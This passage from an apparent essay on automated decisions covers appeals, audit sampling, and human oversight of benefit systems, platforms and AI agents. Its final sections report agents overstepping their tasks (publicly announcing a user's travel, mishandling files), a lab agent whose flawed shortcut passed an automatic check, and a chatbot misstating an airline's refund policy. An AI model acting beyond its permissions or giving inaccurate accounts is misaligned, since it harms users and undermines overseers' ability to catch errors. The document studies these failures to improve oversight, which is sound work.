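Agencies most resist continuing payments during an appeal, because some people who appeal will lose. Suppose 200 people appeal, each receives $700 a month, a decision takes two months, and 120 of them win. If the agency stops paying during the appeal, it withholds $168,000 from people who were entitled to it. If it keeps paying, it gives $112,000 to the 80 people who weren't entitled to it, and it can recover some of that. A few people will appeal only to get two more months of payments. Deciding appeals in two weeks would make that much less attractive and cut both sums by about three-quarters.

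Some decisions have to take effect at once. A ride-hailing company can't let a driver accused of assault keep picking up passengers, though it could compensate the driver if the accusation turns out to be false. It can let a driver accused of taking long detours keep working while it investigates, because it can watch the fares in the meantime.

### An appeal that only repeats the check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults under 60 with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checked each applicant against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and against the deposits in their bank account. It refused anyone whose deposits exceeded a set limit, which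 later became R624 a month. If the databases and the bank disagreed, it used the bank's figure.

In January 2025, a High Court judge held that much of this was unconstitutional (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The bank check also treated every deposit as income, whatever the money was for.

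Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they hadn't included in the original application. Suppose a man's sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The software counts the R700 as income and rejects his application. The tribunal sees the same R700, but he can't show it his sister's message or the pharmacy receipt, so even conscientious members have no basis for a different decision.

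The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. Twala ordered the government to accept new evidence and to let people apply at the agency's offices. He doubted that a better appeal would be enough, because applicants would wait too long for it. He also struck down the database and bank checks. Both sides agreed that 10% to 15% of approved applicants still received no money in a typical month.

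The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November. At the hearing, the department's lawyer said that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct the relevant database, after which the tribunal checks the databases again (both sides' arguments are in Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, much as HMRC did with families it suspected of moving abroad. Being able to correct a database also wouldn't help the man with the R700, because his bank's record is accurate.

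The department also argued that its staff could never replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month. That is a reasonable defence of automating the first decision but a weaker defence of automating appeals. The campaigners' lawyer says people lodge a million appeals a month. If each took ten minutes, they would occupy about 1,400 officials for six hours every working day. That is a large staff, but many of the appeals would not arise if the software ignored one-off deposits.

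Staff would also have to be where people could find them. The department pointed to kiosks at the agency's offices, but the campaigners' lawyer said it had only piloted them at some. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reported that the judges asked whether such help was enough for people without a phone or internet access.

### Two reviewers who never spoke to the driver

An appeal can fail in the same way even when people review the case. Several London drivers lost their Uber accounts and their income because the company believed they had committed fraud. Uber told the Dutch courts that software only raised the suspicion, and that specialist employees then investigated and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

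In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that nobody had heard the drivers' side or contacted them personally. The court had no example of the team blocking an account and talking to the driver before deciding whether to close it. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated under the GDPR.

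Requiring a second reviewer to agree adds little when both reviewers see the same fraud signals. A detour might be due to a closed road or a passenger who wanted to stop at a cash machine. The driver knows the reason, but the software may have no record of it, so one reviewer who telephones the driver could be more useful than two who don't.

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), the court also ordered Uber to explain the factors behind the decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber could leave out some details to protect its trade secrets, but it could not refuse to explain anything. Metikoš objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. When a person dismisses a driver because of a fraud score, the driver has just as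 much need to know what went into the score.

Uber did not comply promptly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against the company in October 2023, with a penalty of €584,000.

The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber in August 2026 came from a separate complaint. A French human rights group filed it in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from France's privacy regulator, CNIL. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number suggests a proper hearing would have taken little staff time, since one employee could have telephoned all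 126 drivers in a few weeks. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, so a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action for them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive should make such cases rarer because it requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. According to *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, platforms must also give written reasons and provide a human contact who can explain the decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, though Parekh and Bell warned in *EU Platform Work Directive* that it was uncertain how they would do so.

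### When a customer can't find anyone

Customers usually have weaker rights than claimants or workers, but losing an account can mean losing a business or years of photographs. In 2025 a number of Instagram users reported that Meta had banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which they denied. Their appeals in the app failed, and Meta restored some of the accounts only after BBC journalists asked its press office about them, which suggests that its staff could recognise a mistake when they looked.

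Knowing an employee may not help either. The former Uber and Skype engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer could not unblock accounts himself. When a fraud model had banned someone he was told was legitimate, he could only report it and hope the responsible team would make an exception or adjust the model, but usually nothing changed.

Fraudsters appeal too, so support staff who restored an account whenever the person appealing sounded upset would soon give fraudsters access to stolen accounts. A company can manage this risk and still hear appeals by checking the person's identity, having someone who can see the original evidence review the case, and blocking large payments from a restored account for the first week.

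Dan Luu argues that companies could employ more people who can reverse decisions, but it is unclear whether customers would pay for them. The economist David Friedman, in a discussion with readers of his blog after bad experiences with automated support at Uber and Amazon, argued that a company bears the cost of wasting its customers' time because people will pay less for a worse service. Uber at first ignored the substance of his complaint, but refunded him when he tried again. Amazon closed one reader's publishing account, which held more than 200 books, and the reader tried three times through automated support without getting the account back or receiving an explanation.

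Friedman's argument works better for slow refunds than for wrongful bans. Many customers need a refund at some point and can compare how companies handle it. Very few are ever banned, and hardly anyone chooses an email provider by how it treats people it has locked out.

#### Air Canada: a person without the authority to pay

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's wording was misleading, but Air Canada still refused to refund the difference.

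Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The airline customer reached a person who agreed that the chatbot had misled him, but this didn't change the outcome. Few customers would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so a tribunal ruling protects the next customer only if the company changes its procedure. An airline could, for example, let support staff honour any written promise from its chatbot up to C$1,000. The airline would then have a reason to correct the chatbot quickly.

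#### Klarna: good averages and bad disputes

Automated support can also be better than the staff it replaces. One of Friedman's readers preferred it to call centres where people follow a script and know little about the product. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant in early 2024. After a month, the company reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

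In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of the company's service. Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always speak to a person, while its AI assistant continued to handle most chats.

These statements can be reconciled. Average scores mostly reflect routine questions, such as when a payment is due, so software that answers those instantly can raise the average even if it handles disputes badly. The following scores, out of five, are invented.

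| | Share of chats | Score with staff | Score with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 95% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Disputed decisions | 5% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| All chats | 100% | 4.19 | 4.35 |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the change had worked. The company should report disputes separately and measure whether it settled them correctly, as well as how fast. AI models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap on disputes may be smaller now. But even a better model can't refund a customer unless the company has authorized it to.

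The asymmetric design for benefit claims would suit many companies. Software could approve a refund, but only a person could refuse one. When the software hands a case to a person, it should pass on the conversation so far, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

### What EU law requires of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms most of the items on the list. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, and it must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to make them. Very small companies are exempt.

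The word "supervise" is weak because a platform might argue that it covers one employee monitoring a dashboard of automated replies. The Amsterdam court's approach to Uber suggests that a better test is whether the platform can point to complaints where a person learned something new and changed the outcome.

The DSA also requires platforms to give users a way to contact them that isn't fully automated. A separate directive, which has applied since June 2026, lets people buying financial services online ask for a person instead of a chatbot, mainly before they sign. Neither rule ensures that the person who answers can reverse a decision.

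Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026 it received 24,000 disputes, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, and issued over 10,000 decisions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month of that year as in the first. Its start-up grant came from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board (Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*), so publishing its methods and results matters for its credibility.

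Platforms don't have to give these bodies the information they need. Appeals Centre Europe complains that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms don't provide the content in dispute. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the suspension was justified.

The bodies' decisions aren't binding either. User Rights, another dispute body, found that platforms had ultimately handled 64.9% of cases in line with its view, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. That figure includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change, so the rate for cases where it sided with the user must be lower.

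### Why overturn rates mislead

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It can't measure how many decisions were originally wrong, though people often use it that way.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions in a year. People appeal 200 of them, and the agency reverses 120, an overturn rate of 60%. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the overturn rate doesn't show how many of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, because nobody has examined the other 9,800. The total could be anywhere from 120 (1.2%), if all of those were right, to 9,920 (99.2%), if all of them were wrong.

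People who appeal aren't a random selection. Some have an obviously strong case, while others have more time or a friend who understands the forms. Those with the least money and the worst health may be the least likely to appeal, even when the agency has plainly made a mistake.

The overturn rate can even get worse when the service gets better. Suppose the agency adds a telephone line and writes clearer letters, and appeals rise from 200 to 1,000. Some of the new appeals are weak, and the agency reverses 400 decisions in total. The overturn rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, although 280 more people have had a wrong decision corrected. A manager with a target for the overturn rate could also move it in either direction by changing how hard it is to appeal.

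#### Three rates from one dispute body

Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate depends heavily on whether default decisions are counted. It examined the content in about 3,000 of its 10,000 decisions and found for the user in 59% of those. In the other 7,000 or so, it issued a default decision because it couldn't review the content. Its first report had counted such defaults as overturned. Counting them that way would put the year's overturn rate at about 88%, but most of that would reflect platforms' failure to respond, which doesn't prove that their original decisions were wrong.

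The 59% mixes different kinds of dispute. Euronews (2026) reports that the body reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. If those are among the 3,000 cases, they account for about 980 of the roughly 1,770 wins, and users won about 790 of the other 1,600, or 49%. A figure closer to half than to 88% is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often platforms wrongly remove posts or suspend accounts. Even that figure covers only people who found the body, filed a dispute and got the platform to hand over the content.

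User Rights judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. User Rights and Appeals Centre Europe may receive quite different disputes, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean that User Rights is stricter.

#### When hardly any appeals succeed

A low rate of successful appeals is no more reassuring. The campaigners' lawyer in the South African case said that the tribunal refused 99% of appeals and called this a "massive red flag", but a government department could take the same figure as proof that its software was nearly always right.

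Other evidence supports the lawyer. Twala's judgment quotes a 2021 estimate by University of Cape Town researchers that the system wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. They may have been almost everyone it rejected. The estimate predates the current rules, and the tribunal may now receive many hopeless appeals. But a tribunal that could consider only the original application and unreliable records would refuse nearly everyone, whether or not they were eligible.

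#### Looking at the people who didn't appeal

An agency can narrow the range of 120 to 9,920 wrong decisions by examining some of the decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose experienced staff review a random 300 of these 9,800 decisions, contact the people affected and find that 15 were wrong. That is 5%, which suggests about 490 wrong decisions among the 9,800. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives about 610. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 400 and 900.

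The staff have to gather facts that the original decision left out. If they only reread the file, they will repeat its mistakes, as the South African tribunal did.

Each successful appeal can also help the agency find other people with the same problem. When the woman paid every four weeks wins, the official should record why, and someone should search for every claimant whose benefit stopped in a month with two paydays. There could be 10,000 of them in the earlier example, and the agency can restore their payments without waiting for them to complain.

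## Checking the system as a whole

Searching for everyone who is paid every four weeks helps only after one of them has appealed and won. An agency can find the fault sooner by reviewing its decisions in bulk.

### What single files don't reveal

A caseworker who opens the file of the woman on four-week pay finds that $2,200 is more than $1,800, so the software has applied the rule correctly. If the agency has 10,000 claimants like her and 50 caseworkers, each caseworker sees about four such files a week among many others.

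The error is easier to see in the totals. With thirteen paydays in twelve months, about one in twelve of these claimants has two paydays in any given month, so the agency wrongly stops about 830 payments a month, or 8.3% of the group's payments. If it stops only 1% of payments to people paid monthly, a short table of stops by pay cycle would show the difference. The table wouldn't be enough to establish the cause, because the two groups might really earn different amounts. Someone would still have to read a few of the files and consider whether the rule makes sense.

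This idea predates most of the software. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a recommendation from a body that advises US federal agencies, described managing a whole caseload as the management side of due process. The recommendation covered awards as well as refusals, which matters because people rarely challenge an award. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, credits the phrase to the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate.

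*Technological Due Process*, a law article on automated government decisions, adds an argument about cost. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefits. Suppose finding the fault in the four-week rule takes $20,000 of analysts' time. That is far too much to spend on one $700 payment, but the fault costs claimants about $580,000 a month, a total that a tribunal hearing one appeal may never see.

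### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers, which a benefits agency could set up like this:

| Layer | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they cause harm | A caseworker cancels one stop |
| Systemic | Study results over time and change the software, staffing or procedures | An analyst compares stops by pay cycle and gets the rule rewritten |
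| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | An auditor compares the agency's letters with the law on notices |

The people in each layer need to share information, such as a caseworker's doubts about a rule, and to know who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues used their framework to describe a hiring system, they found that two people were both formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The framework is a practical way to find gaps, though they applied it to only four examples and didn't measure whether it prevented harm.

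### Survivors' benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Since 2020 it has phased in software that reads scanned death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, awards the money and writes to the family. Claims that the software can't grant go to staff, as in the asymmetric design, so the case is a good test of what can still go wrong when software makes only favourable decisions.

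*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined a random sample of 160 of the estimated 8,100 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024.

| | Legal or procedural defects | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 160 | 9 |
| Estimate for all 8,100 grants | At least 8,000 | At least 2%, or about 190 |
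| Money involved | Not measured | At least $2.7 million |
| Typical fault | The decision doesn't list the evidence | No medical evidence linking the death to military service |

Almost every decision or letter was defective, but most of the families were entitled to the benefit. The headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) blurs this distinction. WHQR also describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, although that figure includes underpayments.

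The inspectors reported a lower limit for improper payments because their sample contained only nine. Their central estimate was 418 improper payments, about 5% of the total, worth $6.7 million, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 124 to 713.

*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a family's claim that the software approved in two days, for $22,692. VA had accepted that the veteran's high blood pressure was connected to military service. But the death certificate listed a different condition, pulmonary hypertension, as the cause of death, and nobody had obtained a medical opinion linking the two.

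The defective letters could also harm families who received the right amount. At least 7,000 omitted "favourable findings", such as a finding that the death resulted from military service. These findings normally bind officials who review the claim later, so a widow could rely on them if VA tried to withdraw her benefit. Many letters also left out the dates when VA received her documents. Those dates could help her notice that her payments had started too late.

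Other defects mattered less. About 6,500 internal summaries listed information in the wrong order. At least 7,900 decisions lacked a long explanation that VA's manual then required. Staff often left it out of manual decisions too, and VA dropped the requirement in March 2025. The inspectors didn't sample manual decisions, so their review can't show whether people did better than the software.

#### The weaker checklist

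In April 2020 a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement. The inspectors found similar errors in 20 further decisions from September and October 2025.

VA did check automated decisions during those years. Its checklist covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. Unlike the checklist for manual claims, it didn't cover whether the letter contained everything the law requires.

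VA replied that manual checklists are meant to catch variation between people, which software doesn't have. That justifies reading fewer letters, but not skipping them all. The software builds its letters from the same template, so a lawyer who compared one of them with the law could have found a fault affecting thousands of families.

#### What VA told Congress

The PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded veterans' benefits, required VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its computer systems. The plan had to describe how VA would apply certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to decide whether to grant claims.

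VA's *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) repeated both principles and described software that proposes a decision for a claims processor to review. It listed the system that grants survivors' claims as "Pension Automation" in a long table of software. According to VA OIG, neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that the system granted some claims without human involvement.

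A week before the Act became law, VA's lawyers had advised that the word "should" made the principles aspirational, and that VA could still pay some survivors automatically. This is a reasonable reading, but the Act also required VA to explain how it would apply the principles, and members of Congress couldn't debate the exception because they didn't know about it.

Even accurate statements could leave people with the wrong impression. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reported that a VA official told a House hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That statement does not cover survivors' claims, which are a separate benefit.

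#### VA's reply

VA agreed to revise the checklist and consulted its lawyers again about the plan. It only partly accepted the recommendation to fix the software, insisting that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But the letters typically referred families to a generic list of legal criteria and gave no findings about their own case. VA's quality staff had also agreed with the inspectors about the errors. VA set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for improving the letters, and in May a spokesman told Nieberg that it was on track to carry out the recommendations later in the year.

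### How many cases to check

A random sample of a few hundred cases can reveal a lot about a very large system. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random cases include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is about 5%. An agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a shortcut for this calculation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations, the highest plausible rate of adverse events is 3 ÷ n.

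Estimating an error rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. For a margin of error m, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a rate of about 2% with a margin of one percentage point requires 753 cases. At 12 minutes each, one reviewer could check them in about five weeks.

| What the agency wants to establish | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 5%, if it finds no errors | 60 |
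| The rate is below 1%, if it finds no errors | 300 |
| The rate is below 0.1%, if it finds no errors | 3,000 |
| A rate of about 2%, to within one point | 750 |
| A rate of about 2%, to within half a point | 3,000 |

These numbers hardly change whether the system makes 100,000 decisions or 10 million, but they hold only if the people checking recognise every error. If they miss half the errors, 300 clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2%. And if their checklist leaves out the letters, as VA's did, even a million clean cases would provide no evidence about the letters.

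Random samples can easily miss rare harms. Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops one payment in 5,000 because it confuses two people with the same name. If it makes a million decisions a year, that harms 200 people, but a random sample of 300 decisions has only about a 6% chance of including one of them. The agency would need to check 15,000 random cases to be 95% sure of finding one. It would do better to search for claimants who share a name and date of birth with someone else, and check those.

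**Small groups.** Suppose 2% of claimants are self-employed, and the software gets 30% of their cases wrong but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is about 1.6%, which might seem acceptable. A random sample of 300 claimants would include about six self-employed people, with perhaps two errors among them, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. A separate sample of 100 self-employed people would contain about 30 errors.

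An agency has to weight such samples when it combines them. The VA inspectors took half their sample from deaths involving high blood pressure, which made up 12% of the grants, because early tests had suggested a higher risk there. In the overall estimate, each of those cases represented about 12 decisions, while each of the others represented about 90.

### Starting with a cap

A cap on new cases limits how many errors a system can make, whereas sampling finds errors that have already happened. Suppose an agency wants to send 5,000 repayment demands a week, and 20% of them would be wrong. If it starts at full speed, it wrongly demands money from 1,000 people in the first week. With a cap of 100 a week, that number is 20. After three weeks under the cap, the agency has 300 cases, few enough for staff to read every one.

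The agency should decide in advance what would justify raising the cap, such as no more than three serious errors in those 300. It also has to wait until most people have had time to reply, which is easier at HMRC's relaunch pace of 50 new cases a week than at 5,000. The first cases should come from every region, or the agency may not discover a local problem until it has removed the cap.

A staged rollout can also show whether the software causes errors, if the agency picks the first offices at random and compares them with the rest. VA had a chance to do something like this with Automated Decision Support, a different tool, which gathers and summarises evidence for staff who decide disability claims. According to its modernisation plan, VA tested the tool in four regional offices and added four more by December 2022.

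A good comparison then might have helped settle a later dispute. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the number of evidence-gathering errors VA found when veterans challenged decisions rose from 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to 329,000 in 2026. VA denies that the tool is responsible and says four times as many denials now go to a higher-level review. That could explain most of the increase, but the share of decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from 23% to 35%.

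VA also cites an accuracy rate of almost 94% in its own sample. This is compatible with the other figures because the sample scores each medical condition separately. If a claim covers five conditions and VA gets each right 94% of the time, it gets all five right in only about 73% of claims, assuming the errors are unrelated. Veterans whose claims contain a mistake are also more likely to ask for a review. We can't tell from these figures whether the tool is to blame, because VA's published statistics don't separate the software's errors from its employees'.

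### Signals worth watching

Samples take weeks to check, so an agency also needs faster signs of trouble.

| Signal | Possible cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| More calls | A confusing letter, or many wrong decisions | Listen to 20 calls |
| Complaints from one town or employer | A faulty data feed | Compare its records with the original documents |
| More appeals, or more that succeed | A bad rule, or an easier appeals process | Group the appeals by reason |
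| A sudden change in the share of cases flagged | A change in the data or code | List everything that changed that week |

Weekly figures vary somewhat by chance. In the staffing example, the software flags about 4,860 of 100,000 claims a week. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 200, so a week with 5,300 flags would need an explanation. Real caseloads also vary with the seasons, so the agency should use the past year's figures to set the threshold for an alarm.

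A drop to zero complaints can also be a warning, since the complaints form may have stopped working. Staff can report faults too, as the VA analyst did in 2020. But a warning achieves nothing if managers treat it as a single case or dismiss it, as Australian officials did when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

### An owner, and someone who can suspend the system

One named person should be responsible for acting on these signals. FedScoop's *VA OIG* reports on another VA system, in which staff can override the software's disability ratings. Managers and quality teams weren't using the system's tools for monitoring overrides, and some staff didn't know the tools existed.

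The owner needs a budget for repairs and a deadline for answering each warning. Someone outside the team should have to agree before a warning is closed. Under that rule, a lawyer could have reviewed the 2020 decision to leave VA's letters unchanged.

Someone other than the owner should run the quality sample, because an owner judged on the results has a reason to make them look good. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied a programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals in which lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, concluded in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of the board's performance. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the board had not fully assessed the causes of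 its common errors.

Auditors also need the authority to suspend the system. VA's inspectors shared their preliminary findings in March 2025, but they could only make recommendations, and the software was still producing defective letters that autumn. Gaube and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which a hospital's clinical lead can suspend an AI tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to its supplier.

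A suspension should be as narrow as the fault allows. Halting every automatic grant at VA would have delayed money for thousands of bereaved families, most of whom were entitled to it. VA could instead have sent the cases of deaths involving high blood pressure to staff, about four each working day, and kept paying the other families while it corrected the letters.

When software takes money from people, auditors should be able to suspend it at once. Before suspending automatic grants, they need to know that staff can take over the claims or that the agency will pay applicants provisionally. In either case, the affected part should stay off until a new sample shows that the repair worked. If an elected body originally approved the system, as Green proposes, that body should see those results before the agency restarts it.

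## Supervising AI agents without losing the skill to do so

Sampling works well on software that applies the same rule thousands of times, but less well on AI agents. An agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. It may take different steps each time it runs the same task, so a sound result is weaker evidence that later results will be sound.

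### What an agent adds to the job

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A rule-based program would compare the order date with a 30-day limit and output "refund" or "refuse". The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, decides that the parcel arrived late, works out an amount, pays it and writes a reply. It might also take an action nobody had listed in advance, such as sending a replacement or changing the address on the account.

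Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, write that the user of an AI agent delegates discretion, handing over the choice of how to do a task as well as the work of doing it. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal, plan badly or carry out a good plan wrongly, and in each case the output may look fine.

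The records that would reveal such a mistake can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their steps would have had to read 7,230 words.

The person who should do this checking is often the one who wanted the task done. A caseworker who reviews decisions to stop benefits is employed to oversee them, but a shop employee who tells an agent to clear the refund queue wants the queue cleared and also has to notice if the agent pays the wrong customer.

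### Checking agents' work in a laboratory

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks. Scientists have to defend how they reached a result, so they look closely at an agent's method.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team found the error only by reconstructing the calculation. Similarly, a refund agent could pay the correct $40 by copying the amount from the previous customer's order.

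Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time to matter. Sterz and colleagues' conditions partly overlap with these, but timing matters more with agents because an early mistake affects every later step. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on letting people intervene and neglected helping them understand and observe the agent. An employee who can't tell that the agent has opened the wrong order won't know to press the pause button.

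They divide the work into three practices:

| Practice | What people do | Example from the laboratory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, before the run | Set limits and give instructions | Deciding how much of the method to put in the prompt | Too little leaves the agent guessing; too much defeats the purpose of delegating |
| Real-time monitoring | Watch for signs of failure and step in | Plotting a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate | The agent acts faster than people can read |
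| Post-hoc auditing, after the run | Reconstruct what the agent did | Finding the single fly behind the group average | The harm may already be done |

The leg plot is a good model for checks in an office, because people could see from one picture that the analysis had gone wrong, without reading a log. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently, every label could shift by one frame while the plot still looked right.

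The laboratory case is better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring, because the team examined runs afterwards and didn't watch agents continuously. Passi and Singh also don't measure whether their recommendations help people catch more errors. Some of the recommendations are sensible regardless, such as buying an agent only if its logs will be accessible and naming who can halt it or revoke its passwords.

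### The argument that overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent asks for approval so often that users stop reading the requests, and it does the work that used to keep their skills fresh. Users start relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Developers may then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, which would reward confident summaries that tired people accept.

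The last step is the most original and has the least evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop.

They also disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents, as users did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is still running. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Their evidence of decline includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which shows much about an employee approving refunds.

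The argument also combines loss of attention with loss of skill, which need different remedies. A break can restore attention, which can fail within an hour, but not skill, which fades over months.

### What people do with approval requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, that figure is ambiguous, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

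In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

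#### Two experiments

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People whose approval was needed for every action still allowed these seven 40% of the time. The figure falls to 32% if we exclude one of the seven, a harmless call to the airport that most of them allowed.

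Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. This counts against the idea that people will read more carefully if the agent asks less often. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to test the fatigue of a working week.

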